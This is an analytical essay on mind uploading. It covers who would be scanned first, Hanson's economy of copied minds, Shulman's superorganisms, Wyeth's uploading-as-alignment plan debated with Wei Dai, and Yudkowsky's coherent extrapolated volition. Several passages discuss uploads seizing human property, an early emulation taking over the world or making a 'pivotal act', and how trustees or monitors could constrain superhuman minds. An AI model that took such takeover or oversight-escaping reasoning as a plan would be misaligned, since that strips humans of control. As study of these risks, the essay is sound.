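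Earlier studies by the Helsinki group suggest that some of these differences could fade. Neuroscience News' *Sci-Fi Fans Enthusiastic For Digitizing the Brain* reports that American men approved of uploading more than women did, but that the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for interest in science fiction. That interest might matter less if uploading became as familiar as IVF.

*Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* quotes results showing that people who condemned suicide approved of uploading more than others did, which surprised the researchers. Participants read a story in which a scientist loses his body but wakes up safely, and they apparently did not see this as a death. Some people who object to suicide might therefore accept destructive scanning, although the story's safe outcome makes that easy.

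### Quotas, lotteries and the price of a scan

The first brain scanned may come from a hospital patient rather than from the cryonics movement. The cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped came from an operation on an epilepsy patient. A hospital that emulated whole brains might ask its dying patients first, and the one who agreed could easily be a religious, conservative woman. She would still live near an advanced hospital in a rich country, so the prediction about nationality is more reliable than the one about sex or belief.

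A funder could also try to recruit fairly. Citizens' assemblies often invite people at random and then draw lots among those who accept, so that the group matches the population on sex, age and other characteristics. An emulation project could do the same across countries and religions. The British survey suggests that some people well outside the cryonics movement would be interested.

But quotas would make the group representative only in the traits they cover. A devout Nigerian grandmother who agreed to be scanned would fill a place, yet she might have little in common with others who fit that description, most of whom would probably refuse. If they refuse because they think the soul leaves the body at death, the scans will leave out the very values that the project wants to include. Choosing volunteers by lottery would not solve this, and extending the lottery to everyone else would mean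 killing people without their consent.

The group would also have to be fairly large. Suppose one person in ten holds some view. If a perfect lottery drew ten people, the chance that none of them held it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Ten people picked at random from a group that was 85 per cent men, as Marty's was, would all be men about one time in five. With 100 people, the chance of missing the view held by one person in ten falls to about 0.003 per cent. But at $100 billion per map, scanning 100 people would cost $10 trillion, and any funder would be tempted to stop at one or two.

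How wide a range of people could be scanned first depends heavily on how fast the price falls. The cost per neuron dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm map, in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, halving about every five years. At that pace, the price of a human scan would take about a century to fall from $100 billion to $100,000. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a much steeper drop, to around $1 per neuron by 2030. If the price kept falling a hundredfold every five years, a human scan would reach $100,000 in 15 years.

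Once one person has been uploaded, making another copy takes only more computers, which is the starting point for Robin Hanson's economy of copied minds. Scanning someone new requires another brain and, at first, a lot of money. One person's copies could therefore hold a great many jobs before the hundredth person could afford a scan.

A wider group might still be scanned before uploads had much influence if the early uploads could do little useful work. That is quite possible, since the first human emulations may be slow, faulty or unable to learn. They would also be expensive to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a human brain would take 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, about a thousand times as much as a mouse brain. If these problems took 20 years to fix, and the price of scanning fell quickly in that time, hundreds of people from many countries could be scanned by then.

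If the first uploads worked well, someone would have to deliberately delay copying them. The project's owners could promise to scan 100 people before copying any of them. They would need enough money to keep the promise, and rivals would have to be unable or unwilling to run their own upload sooner. A single international project could perhaps manage this, but two companies racing each other probably could not.

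Preserving brains widely now would cost less than waiting for cheap scans. A programme that offered free preservation through hospices in many countries could build up a varied store of brains decades before anyone could scan them. The plan depends on preserved structure being enough, which the surveyed neuroscientists thought slightly less likely than not. It also depends on the scanner's eventual owner drawing from the whole store rather than picking the people they most admire.

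## Robin Hanson's economy of copied minds

In a 1994 magazine essay and a 2016 book, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson worked out what might happen if uploads were much cheaper to copy than to scan. He expects competition between copies to change what people value as well as who gets the jobs.

### One lawyer and her copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that engineers learn to model a brain piece by piece before anyone understands intelligence well enough to program it. Programmers already move old software to new machines without redesigning it, and he thinks engineers might be able to do the same with brains.

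He then imagines an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, on the condition that the original keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings while the copy starts with nothing. She doesn't especially want company, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. It would already know contract law and could start earning at once. If its wages would cover its hardware and a bearable standard of living, she may well agree. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow to buy its hardware.

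Each copy can then accept the same offer, and as the copies multiply, wages fall to the lowest level that any such lawyer would accept. Even if most uploaded lawyers refused those terms, copies of one willing lawyer could fill every vacancy. There are now more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them are copies of one woman, and many of the human ones are out of work. Other trades would follow, since an upload could borrow money to learn one and then sell copies of the trained version.

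Hanson thought that if scanning stayed expensive compared with copying, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. He also argued that delaying uploading would make this worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the earliest uploads would have a bigger advantage over latecomers.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates wages, speeds and growth rates in an economy of uploads, which he calls "ems". Once about a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs, he expects nearly all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Most wages would go to the thousand most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original person. In the introduction, he compares their members to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. A typical upload would run about a thousand times faster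 than a human, and the economy would double every month or so. The era might last a year or two by the calendar but would feel like millennia to the uploads. Biological humans could no longer earn wages and would live on their investments.

According to Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson puts the odds that his forecast is completely accurate below one in a thousand. He assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when uploads arrived, which already looks wrong because AI has advanced much faster than that. The economy he describes would now require a world that stopped developing AI but kept improving computers and brain scanning.

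### How few people a large population can come from

A trillion uploads could hold the values of very few people. If they came from ten originals with the unequal shares in the earlier example, where one person supplied 91 per cent, the effective number of sources would be about 1.2. Hanson expects less concentration. In *The Future of Inequality*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he guessed that most uploads would come from a few hundred well-known clans and that probably no clan would have more than a third of the total. The effective number can vary a great deal within those limits.

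| Where the copies come from | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|
| 1,000 clans of equal size | 1,000 |
| 1,000 clans, with the second half as big as the largest, the third a third as big, and so on | 34 |
| One clan with a third of the copies, and 999 sharing the rest equally | 9 |
| One clan with 91 per cent, and nine with 1 per cent each | 1.2 |

Individual professions could be more concentrated than the whole economy. Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, as a few brands dominate most kinds of groceries. In the data he cites on 1,171 brands, the biggest brand had 75 per cent of its market. That much concentration would matter a lot in a police force, though it might not among accountants.

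Small advantages would also compound. Suppose a thousand clans start at equal size and one grows 10 per cent faster than each of the others in every round of copying. After 50 rounds, it would be 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as large as each of the others and have about 11 per cent of all copies. After 100 rounds, it would have 93 per cent, and the effective number of sources would have fallen from 1,000 to 1.15.

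Real clans would run into limits before that. Copies of a brilliant lawyer may be mediocre surgeons, and Hanson thought that a large family of copies might think too much alike for creative work. Still, in the book's chapter *Variations*, he expects the top clans to slowly take a larger share of jobs and capital.

Ordinary families cannot multiply like this. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. A woman with nine children, whose children and grandchildren also had nine each, would have 729 great-grandchildren. But each would have seven other great-grandparents, carry about an eighth of her genes, and need about twenty years to grow up. Genetically enhanced children would face the same limits. Parents could clone an enhanced child, but the clone would start life as a baby with the child's genes and none of the child's convictions.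 A copy of the lawyer, or a copy of that copy, has all of the lawyer's convictions from the start.

### The values that competition would favour

Human values evolve slowly because children take decades to raise and often end up disagreeing with their parents. Hanson argued that copying uploads would remove both obstacles. As wages fell, uploads who disliked the terms would stop making copies, while those who valued even a hard life would keep making them. The dominant values would soon be those of "the few initial uploads with the most extreme values". Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people, since they would be the most likely to repay their loans.

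Hanson predicted that uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would lose out. Those who loved having copies for its own sake would multiply quickly and then run short of money. The survivors would treat each copy as an investment and see deleting one as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. They would have few children, because an adult copy needs no upbringing.

In the book he adds that poverty would push uploads towards the values of farming societies, with more respect for order, hierarchy, religion and work. This prediction depends on his theory that people became more liberal because they became richer. Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, disputes the theory in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It. He says that income has almost no correlation with conservatism, since richer people tend to be more liberal on social questions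 and more conservative on economic ones. The prediction that uploads would be devoted to work does not depend on the theory, because employers would select directly for uploads who were.

A weak link between a value and productivity can have a large effect when employers are this selective. A thousand people out of eight billion is one in eight million. If suitability for this kind of work followed a bell curve, those thousand would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. A value that correlated with suitability at only 0.2 would then average 5.3 × 0.2, or about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean among them. Choosing one embryo in ten for intelligence would shift a child's politics by only about a fifth as much. The 1.1 is only illustrative, since the 0.2 is invented, correlations may not hold so far from the average, and the first people scanned would come from a much smaller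 pool than all of humanity.

Caplan thinks Hanson has misjudged which minds would win out. He asks why employers wouldn't copy humble workaholics with little personal life, who would serve them without complaint. In Econlib (2016), he says employers would make a few dozen copies of such a worker, threaten them with death unless they excelled, and see what they could achieve. They would then punish every later copy that achieved less.

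Hanson replied, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers are not especially productive today. He added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless people were killed against their will, those scanned would have agreed to it expecting decent treatment. He also argued that if wages barely covered the cost of hardware, a slave owner would make little profit.

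Calling slavery "rare" is odd, since Hanson's own book lists slaves among the property of farming societies. The point about consent is better, but the promise protects only the copies that stay with the people who made it. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole one copy of an upload, millions of copies might be tortured into working as slaves.

If Caplan is right, counting originals would give the wrong answer about whose values matter. A docile copy mostly acts on its employer's wishes, so a workforce copied from a thousand docile people and owned by five companies would in practice serve five sets of owners. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* records that Caplan also said the whole analysis "hinges on which people get emulated", and that no standard theory predicts this. The objection is fair because the book's method is to apply standard theories.

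It is also unclear how long biological humans would remain the owners. Caplan argues that if they kept their shares, they would be fabulously rich and ultimately in charge, even if few of them had jobs. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* predicts that clever uploads would find a way to take the income from those shares, after which humans would die out unless the uploads supported them. Caplan worries about this too, at least on Hanson's assumptions. He calculates that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance would be around 40 per cent per calendar year. That figure assumes about 100 generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40, and the yearly risk would be about 18 per cent, which is still more than most people would accept.

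### Running, restarting and altering an upload

Whether an upload's values are frozen depends on whether its owner leaves it running, keeps restarting it from a saved state, or alters it to improve its performance.

An upload left running would learn, and its values would presumably change about as slowly per year of experience as other adults' do. But at a thousand times human speed, it would live through a century in 36.5 days. In the earlier illustration of slow change among adults, about a third switched sides over a century, so about a third of these fast uploads would switch in about five weeks. Copies of one person would also diverge. Hanson expects an upload with a million copies to try hard to be different from the others, including in its values.

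He also thinks that minds become less flexible with experience, and on The Jim Rutt Show he guessed that an upload would have to retire after about a subjective century. The younger copy that took its place would probably come from the same clan, with the same childhood and early convictions. This differs from human cohort replacement, in which each new generation grows up in a different world from its parents.

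Restarting has a different effect. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives productivity as one reason owners might prefer it. People work much better at some moments than at others, so an owner could save an upload when it was rested and focused, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour.

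Another reason is trust. An owner could test one saved version exhaustively, including in staged situations, and would then know the loyalties of every copy made from it. Experience might change those loyalties, so the owner would delete each copy after a short time and start a fresh one.

This works best with uploads who accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related uploads who will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, and he thinks some people already have suitable attitudes. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to die a hundred million times if other copies took up her commitments. Shulman argues that superorganisms would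 be so productive that they could easily dominate an unregulated market.

A government could also fill its army, civil service and police with copies of one saved state, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. Shulman says such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The comparison with a snapshot is accurate here, because if the government saved its model police officer in 2080, the police of 2180 would still have the opinions of 2080, even if everyone else had changed their minds.

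Hanson doubts that organisations would go so far. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that copies doing different jobs adapt in different ways, and that what they have learned may be hard to merge into one mind. A company that used only one version would have a worker who was decent at every job but worse at each than a specialist. Contracts could provide much of the same coordination, because an upload could agree before copying that the copy's life would end when it could no longer support itself. This is a good reason to doubt that one superorganism would run the whole economy. It applies less to the police, since a dictator might accept less capable officers if their loyalty were certain.

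Hanson's economy also depends on short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs". An upload makes them at the start of a working day, and they end or retire by its close. At any moment most uploads would be spurs, and when a spur ends, anything it learned or began to doubt that day is lost unless someone passes it on. Hanson also expects that if an upload became depressed or lovesick, someone might replace it with a version saved before the trouble started. An upload that lost faith in its employer could be replaced in the same way.

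Restarting would still not keep values completely fixed unless the saved version never learned anything. Suppose a law firm gives its saved lawyer one week of training a year, saves the result, and does all its work with copies that last a day. The saved lawyer would take 5,200 years to accumulate a century of experience. Her values would drift, but extremely slowly by the standards of the people around her.

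Altering uploads could change their values much faster. Shulman describes owners giving thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, using the best performers as templates for the next round, and deleting the rest. Owners could also change the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. Most of these changes would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive.

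Nobody would have to intend a change in values. Suppose an owner tries 1,000 alterations in each round, and each one shifts some value at random by about 0.05 standard deviations, measured against the normal differences between people. Suppose also that the shift has a correlation of just 0.1 with performance. The best of 1,000 should stand about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so keeping it moves the value by

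3.24 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.016 standard deviations

An inspector comparing one version with the next would hardly notice the change, but after 50 rounds the value would have moved by about 0.8 standard deviations, on top of any accumulated random changes. These numbers are made up too, but they show that even a slight connection with performance can move a value this far.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI alignment, has argued that even careful owners would have trouble making uploads more intelligent without changing what the uploads want. Nobody has a theory of human preferences precise enough to verify that a change to the brain has left them intact. The owners would gain little by keeping an upload nearly as it was, but making it much smarter would mean accepting some drift in its preferences. The upload might eventually become clever enough to protect its preferences, but by then they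 would no longer be the original person's, and it would have no reason to want the old ones back.

Another participant in that discussion replied that human preferences have always changed, and that most people don't consider this a disaster. Some drift might be worth accepting if smarter minds could prevent a catastrophe. A large and varied culture of uploads could also correct individuals who went astray. That correction would require many clans with roughly equal influence, which Hanson's economy would tend to eliminate.

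A saved state offers a partial remedy, because the owner can restart an earlier version and ask whether it endorses the change. The owner would need to ask the first version, because each of the 50 changes might look harmless to the version just before it. The first version could still be wrong, either because it couldn't follow a smarter mind's reasons or because the smarter mind talked it into agreeing. But its answer would be better evidence than anyone has for a human society, whose earlier members are dead.

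### If growth is slower or wages are higher

Caplan calls Hanson's claim that the economy would double every month his "single craziest claim". Hanson bases it on how quickly factories could copy themselves and on two earlier jumps in growth, when farming replaced foraging and when industry replaced farming. Caplan would be amazed if uploads even doubled the present growth rate, because zoning rules, scarce materials and any task that uploads did badly would slow growth.

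Concentration does not depend on who is right about this, because the 117-fold gap between two clans comes from 50 rounds of copying, however long each round takes. The length of a round does affect how much time everyone else has to respond. The gap opens in under a year if a round takes a week, but if a round takes a year, governments have half a century to act, and scanning may become cheap enough for many more people to be scanned.

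Hanson and his readers also disagree about wages. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, he said that a clan would pay for its members' training and take part of their wages in return, so no member could agree to work for the bare cost of its hardware. One reader objected that a single defector could ruin this arrangement, because a copy facing deletion would accept lower pay, and copies of it would then undercut the rest of the clan. Another reader asked who would control the money. If a new technology arrived, the clan might find it most efficient to teach one member, switch off the others and copy the one it had taught.

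This affects values because a clan could afford charity, art or worship only if it had a surplus. If the first reader is right, competition would eliminate any clan that spent much on things that did not improve its work, even if the original person had cared about them deeply. If Hanson is right, some of those things could survive, but only if whoever controlled the clan wanted to pay for them.

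### Votes for originals and limits on copying

*Ideas wanted*, an online post about democracy among uploads, asked what would happen to "one person, one vote" if a person could be copied repeatedly. If every copy had a vote, anyone with enough computers could create a majority. One reader predicted in a reply that a country would have to severely restrict copying or deny most copies a vote.

Hanson agrees that one vote per upload would work badly, and thinks weighting votes by speed might be feasible. But a clan with a million copies, each running at a thousand times human speed, would then have as many votes as a billion ordinary people. Political power would depend on computing power, which caused the concentration to begin with.

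In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley proposes giving each original biological person one vote and one set of rights, which all copies of that person would share. In the example of ten originals, the person who supplies 91 per cent of the copies would have one vote in ten. The effective number of originals would therefore be 10 in the electorate, compared with only 1.2 in the workforce.

One vote may represent a million copies well enough if they were all restarted this morning from one saved state, since they agree about nearly everything. After a subjective century of separate lives, they may disagree about a great deal, but each would still have only a millionth of a vote. The rule also wouldn't limit what a clan could own or which jobs it could hold, so a clan that made up the whole police force might be able to hold power without winning elections.

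Dearnaley recognises that votes are not enough. He points out that having human values does not make someone safe for other people, citing Stalin. He would therefore ban some of the advantages of being software, such as unlimited copying and self-improvement, or attach conditions to them. These might include a loss of mental privacy or supervision by a trustworthy AI smarter than any upload. But many people want uploads because nobody yet knows how to build such an AI, so a society that had one would have much less reason to upload anybody.

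Limits on copying would have to hold in every country, which Hanson says would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance. The pressure to cheat depends on how much copying would speed up growth. If Hanson is right, a country that allowed copying would double its economy twelve times in a year, making it about 4,000 times larger. If Caplan is right, its economy might grow by 6 per cent instead of 3, and a treaty limiting copying might well survive.

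Shulman suggests that superorganisms could help enforce such a treaty. Rival countries could send joint teams of inspectors, made up of copies each side trusted, and restart them regularly from saved states so that they could not carry secrets home. In 1994 Hanson preferred to tax copies and give the money to people who lost their wages. The tax would slow the growth of every clan, but if it were equal for all copies, it would do little to change which clan came to dominate.

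A cap on each clan's share would reduce concentration directly. If no original could supply more than 1 per cent of the copies, the effective number of sources would be at least 100. The project would also have to scan at least 100 people, at up to $100 billion each, before it could fill the workforce with copies.

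## Cole Wyeth's uploading plan and the dispute over whom to choose

A cap on copying guarantees a variety of sources only if somebody has uploaded a variety of people, and someone has to choose them. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, proposed in September 2025 that the way to build a safe superhuman AI is to imitate a particular human. Online discussion of his plan soon turned to whom to imitate. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about philosophical problems in AI safety, pressed him hardest on this.

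### Imitating a person without scanning the brain

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), Wyeth says he has never seen a convincing plan for aligning AI except uploading. Nobody can yet scan a human brain well enough to upload it, so he would train a neural network to predict what one person will do, using a record of that person's actions and plenty of data from their brain and body. He hopes that if the predictions became good enough, the network would be doing roughly what the brain does. It could then run faster than the brain.

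A network given brain data from the moment of decision could read off the choice the person has just made, which would make the task too easy. As training went on, Wyeth would therefore supply data from further and further before the decision, so that the network had to reproduce more of the person's thinking. He would also start from an untrained network instead of adapting a large existing model, so if the attempt failed, the network would probably not start out much smarter than a human.

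Yudkowsky has compared an AI that imitates people to an alien actress, who must be smarter than the person whose actions she predicts. Suppose a man would give a certain answer one time in 1,000. A copy of his brain would give it about that often just by running. But training rewards a network for stating the odds, and estimating odds of 1 in 1,000 to within about 10 per cent takes some 100,000 runs of the copy. Training may therefore favour a cleverer predictor with goals of its own. Wyeth replies that this difference between copying and predicting disappears when the next action is nearly certain, because a single run then gives both the action and the odds. He wants so much brain data in order to make actions that predictable.

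Dai was sceptical because neural networks notoriously fail in conditions unlike those in their training, and having great power would be such a condition. The training data might show how someone treats colleagues and waiters, but not how they would treat a billion people who couldn't refuse them anything.

If the method worked, more people could volunteer because the person survives. Healthy young people could take part, as could believers who would never agree to destructive scanning. But Wyeth expects imitation to use computing power much less efficiently than AI companies' current methods, so his plan works best if governments pause the more dangerous research.

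### What a copy owes its original

Wyeth's argument that an upload would be safe starts with himself. He would not exploit his own emulation, and he believes that as an emulation he would not scheme against the original. Both would want to protect the same friends and family and prevent the same catastrophes. He turns this into two claims:

- **Weak upload sufficiency:** a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. Wyeth is confident of this. Even an emulation that took over the world, he thinks, would guard its original and try to improve her life.
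- **Strong upload sufficiency:** it is possible to get near-perfect alignment, so that the emulation acts as an agent of what the original wanted before the upload. Wyeth thinks this is approximately true of some people and false of others.

He also suspects that no other kind of AI could do as well. He thinks a person's values may be about as complex as her whole mind, so the only way to find out exactly what she values is to run that mind.

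Neither form of sufficiency guarantees anything for third parties. If an emulation of one woman ran the world, weak sufficiency would protect her and leave everyone else dependent on how she felt about them. Wyeth doesn't claim otherwise. He calls belief in "human values" Platonism and advocates only for aligning one AI with one person.

Copying can also change whom a selfish wish is meant to benefit. Wyeth wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and it wouldn't be enough for him if someone else solved them. Such values are indexical, meaning they refer to the person who holds them. An exact copy of a man who wants power for himself may want it for itself, so a very accurate upload could be its original's most determined rival. Wyeth recognises that the transfer can fail for people with highly indexical values.

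He also expects that, without countermeasures, an emulation made by a one-time upload would drift from its original and have to keep studying her just to know her goals. He suspects that in most cases their alignment would eventually break down, reducing strong sufficiency to weak sufficiency or something worse.

One reader thought a fast copy of himself would diverge quickly, since he no longer held the values he had ten years earlier. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the changes in their values. The reader attributed about 70 per cent of that endorsement to people valuing whatever they value now, 20 per cent to self-justification and only 10 per cent to real agreement from the earlier self. Those percentages are guesses, but he was right to consider the earlier self's view, because the later self's approval is weak evidence of whether values have drifted.

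Wyeth's method has an advantage here over destructive scanning because the original person is still alive and can be asked. But if the copy ran a thousand times faster than her, it would live through about 20 years in her first week. She might be unable to understand its reasons for changing, and retraining it to match her would erase whatever it had learned.

### The exchange with Wei Dai

Dai first raised the possibility that there are correct answers about what a person should value, and that an upload might not be able or inclined to find them. Wyeth replied that his plan needed only some uploads to succeed. At worst, he said, the organisers would have to choose the first few batches carefully for "philosophical competence" so that no misconception got locked in.

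Dai feared uploads who got their values wrong because they might have the resources of entire stars or galaxies. Some might do "actively terrible things" with those resources, and others might waste most of them. He agreed that choosing candidates for philosophical competence would relieve this fear, but said many people would oppose the plan because the candidates' views would not represent humanity's views or the objectors' own. For example, he said that philosophical competence correlates strongly with atheism, or causes it, so the first batches would contain far too many atheists.

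He had also assumed that Wyeth meant to upload everyone at about the same time. He asked why the first people uploaded would otherwise choose to upload anyone else once they had power.

Wyeth offered no mechanism that would make it do so. He said he couldn't ensure his own place, though he would fight for one. If he got one, he would probably try to upload "a lot of rationalists in the second batch" and would not become a singleton, a single agent in control of everything. He shared the fear of terrible outcomes and hoped that good government among the emulations could prevent them. He admitted that humanity's record was poor, since it has laws against animal cruelty but also has factory farms. He wrote that he was "trying not to die here" and was less bothered by wasting 10 or 20 per cent of the future's potential.

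The remark about rationalists supports Dai's objection. Marty's impression was that rationalists already make up much of the support for uploading, and a second batch of them would add people without much variety. Elsewhere in the thread, Wyeth said the goal was to become one of the early emulations and shape the culture, regulations and technology that followed. He also wants to upload more than ten people once the technology is well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone, but those who came later would join a society whose rules the first batches had written.

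Dai would rather have a long pause on AI until people understand how philosophy makes progress, and then build an AI assistant good enough at philosophy to help solve alignment. He would probably want human intelligence enhanced before attempting the assistant. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he argues that some AI risks probably need a pause of decades. He told Wyeth that uploading carefully selected people seemed "somewhat ok" but much scarier, partly because power corrupts. Wyeth liked the idea of a long pause but doubted that one could last, since cheaper computers would make it harder to enforce over time.

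### People who are badly aligned with everyone else

A person can be good at philosophy and still be cruel. Another reader pointed out that a flawless upload of someone dangerous would be a dangerous superhuman mind. He described an executive he had met who was charming, good with people and almost completely amoral. He was at least as worried about some of his own ancestors, who were already free to worship as they chose but left to build communities that allowed no disagreement. Screening for psychopathy would rule out the executive but might well not rule out the ancestors, who were sincere people with strict morals.

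Wyeth considered this a much smaller risk than unaligned AI. If some uploads turned out to be "evil sociopaths", the others would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

The number of uploads affects this answer in two ways. Suppose 3 per cent of people are psychopaths and the organisers fail to screen them out. A group of ten would contain at least one psychopath about 26 per cent of the time, and a group of 100 about 95 per cent of the time. But the larger group would also have around 97 other people to restrain its few psychopaths.

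That works only while they have roughly equal power. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley imagines someone who uploads early, raises her IQ to 1,000, and then meets an upload with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. Banding together would hardly help her. It would also fail if the worst person were the first upload and refused to allow a second.

The same reader asked what would happen if a rival company stopped copying humans and built stranger, smarter minds from scratch. Wyeth suggested several ways to beat such a company, including regulation and better methods of self-improvement. He also mentioned a "pivotal act", one decisive move by a small team of early emulations. A team able to make such a move against the rest of the world would be too powerful for anyone else to police, so this answer weakens his answer about sociopaths.

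### How far judgement and representativeness conflict

Dai's example of atheism is one case of a general problem. As with Hanson's employers, strict selection for one quality, here good judgement, also shifts whatever goes with it. Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose one person in ten is an atheist, and treat unbelief as a scale on which atheists are the top tenth. Suppose also that philosophical competence correlates with this scale at just 0.3. The most competent person in every 1,000 would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in competence, and so about

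3.37 × 0.3 ≈ 1.0 standard deviations

towards unbelief. About 39 per cent of these people would be atheists, roughly four times the normal share.

A quota for believers could correct this with little loss of ability. If organisers could test everyone on Earth, the best 100 of eight billion people would all be at least 5.6 standard deviations above average. The best 100 from a religion with 800 million followers would all be at least 5.2 above, provided its followers had the same distribution of ability as everyone else. So on any one trait the organisers think to measure, they can choose a representative group that is nearly as able.

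Any quota leaves people to disagree over the traits it doesn't cover. The 100 most philosophically able Catholics, for example, would include many theologians and professors. The quota's effect might not last either, because if philosophical competence causes atheism, some of these Catholics could lose their faith after a few centuries of thinking. An atheist might say they had discovered the truth, while a believer might say the selection had favoured people who trust argument too much.

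The organisers would also need a test of philosophical competence. In a comment collected in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai says that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that the vast majority seem to lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. If he is right, a random sample of humanity would be a poor choice to run the future, but there would be no neutral way to pick a better group. A panel of secular philosophers and a panel of Islamic jurists could each test candidates for sound reasoning and pass quite different people.

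### Uploads as trustees for everyone

One solution would be to let competent uploads hold power as trustees and use it to do what everyone else would want, so their own values would not need to match humanity's. The best-known account of what everyone would want is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He meant it as a goal for a superhuman AI, but it can also serve as a test of what human trustees could do.

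Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and a helper who knew the facts would give him that one. Yudkowsky extends this to harder cases by asking what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would act where the resulting wishes agree.

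The AI would give less weight to a predicted wish if it was uncertain or self-contradictory, or if Fred would find it hard to understand even after an explanation. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if Fred's distant future self would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons Fred can't grasp, the AI would have a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill Fred's life with them.

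The method is meant to reconcile judgement with representativeness, because everyone supplies the starting values and the AI supplies the competence. A reader asked Yudkowsky whether a rare group might have a better vision that most people would come to share once they were wise enough. He replied that the method was supposed to guess exactly what most people would decide when wise enough. In Dai's example, the AI would take into account whether believers would keep their faith or give it up after learning more, regardless of what the philosophers thought.

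This is much less convincing when uploads replace the AI. Yudkowsky himself warns that a helpful human should not guess at a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He says people are bad at such guesses and have evolved a strong tendency to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. A faithful upload would have that tendency too. If Fred had heard the argument and still disagreed, a trustee who followed this rule would have to accept his answer. Such trustees would do little more than correct factual mistakes, and they could hardly settle the deep disagreements that made trustees seem useful.

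Trustees who went further would need a view of what makes someone wiser. Yudkowsky wants to start from each person's own idea of wisdom, but someone has to interpret it. A secular upload might predict what a devout woman would want after reading a lot of philosophy, even though she would have said that prayer would make her wiser.

They would also need a way to combine everyone's wishes. When a reader of Wyeth's plan suggested one network that emulated all of humanity, Wyeth objected that it would not have values at all until someone specified something like a voting mechanism, and that the result would be arbitrary. He is right that the mechanism can decide the outcome. Suppose three equally large groups rank three possible futures:

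| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settle space | Stay on Earth | Live in virtual worlds |
| 2 | Stay on Earth | Live in virtual worlds | Settle space |
| 3 | Live in virtual worlds | Settle space | Stay on Earth |

Two of the three groups prefer space to Earth, a different two prefer Earth to virtual worlds, and another two prefer virtual worlds to space. A trustee who wants to settle space can hold the vote between Earth and virtual worlds first. Earth wins that vote, then loses to space. Every group votes honestly, but a trustee with a different preference could have changed the order of the votes to get a different result.

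Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He says that programmers deserve no bigger vote than anyone else, but that their choice of method would still make a huge difference.

### What would bind the trustees

Yudkowsky's safeguards depend on the programmers eventually stepping aside. Until then, they may switch the AI off but not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. If an attempt goes badly, the programmers may try another method, but Yudkowsky would allow only about three attempts. Choosing among three options gives them about 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3), where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Sixteen attempts would give them four bits, and he thinks anyone who needed that many would be incompetent.

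Upload trustees would never step aside in this way, because they would still be interpreting people's wishes years later. If they settled 100 questions on which the evidence about those wishes was evenly balanced, they could have up to 100 bits of influence, and they might still believe they were only carrying out humanity's will.

An ordinary trustee who abuses a trust must answer to a court. A court of biological humans would struggle to supervise uploads who thought much faster and argued much better than its judges. A court of other uploads would raise the question of who chose its judges. The supervising AI that Dearnaley proposes might do better, but nobody yet knows how to build one.

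The organisers could instead pick people who keep promises and dislike power. This may be the best protection available, but it means choosing trustees for their values as well as their judgement, which makes the group even less representative. Nobody could test beforehand how the trustees would behave with vast power.

Yudkowsky's method runs into the same conflict even without trustees. He considers the possibility that only 20 per cent of humanity would be kind when extrapolated, and that the other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds. He refuses to write in a bill of rights to prevent this, since that would amount to the programmers taking over the world. But the programmers could refuse to start the AI, and then try again with something like an imaginary civilisation made up only of exceptionally nice people. He too would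 then be giving up representativeness to get better values.

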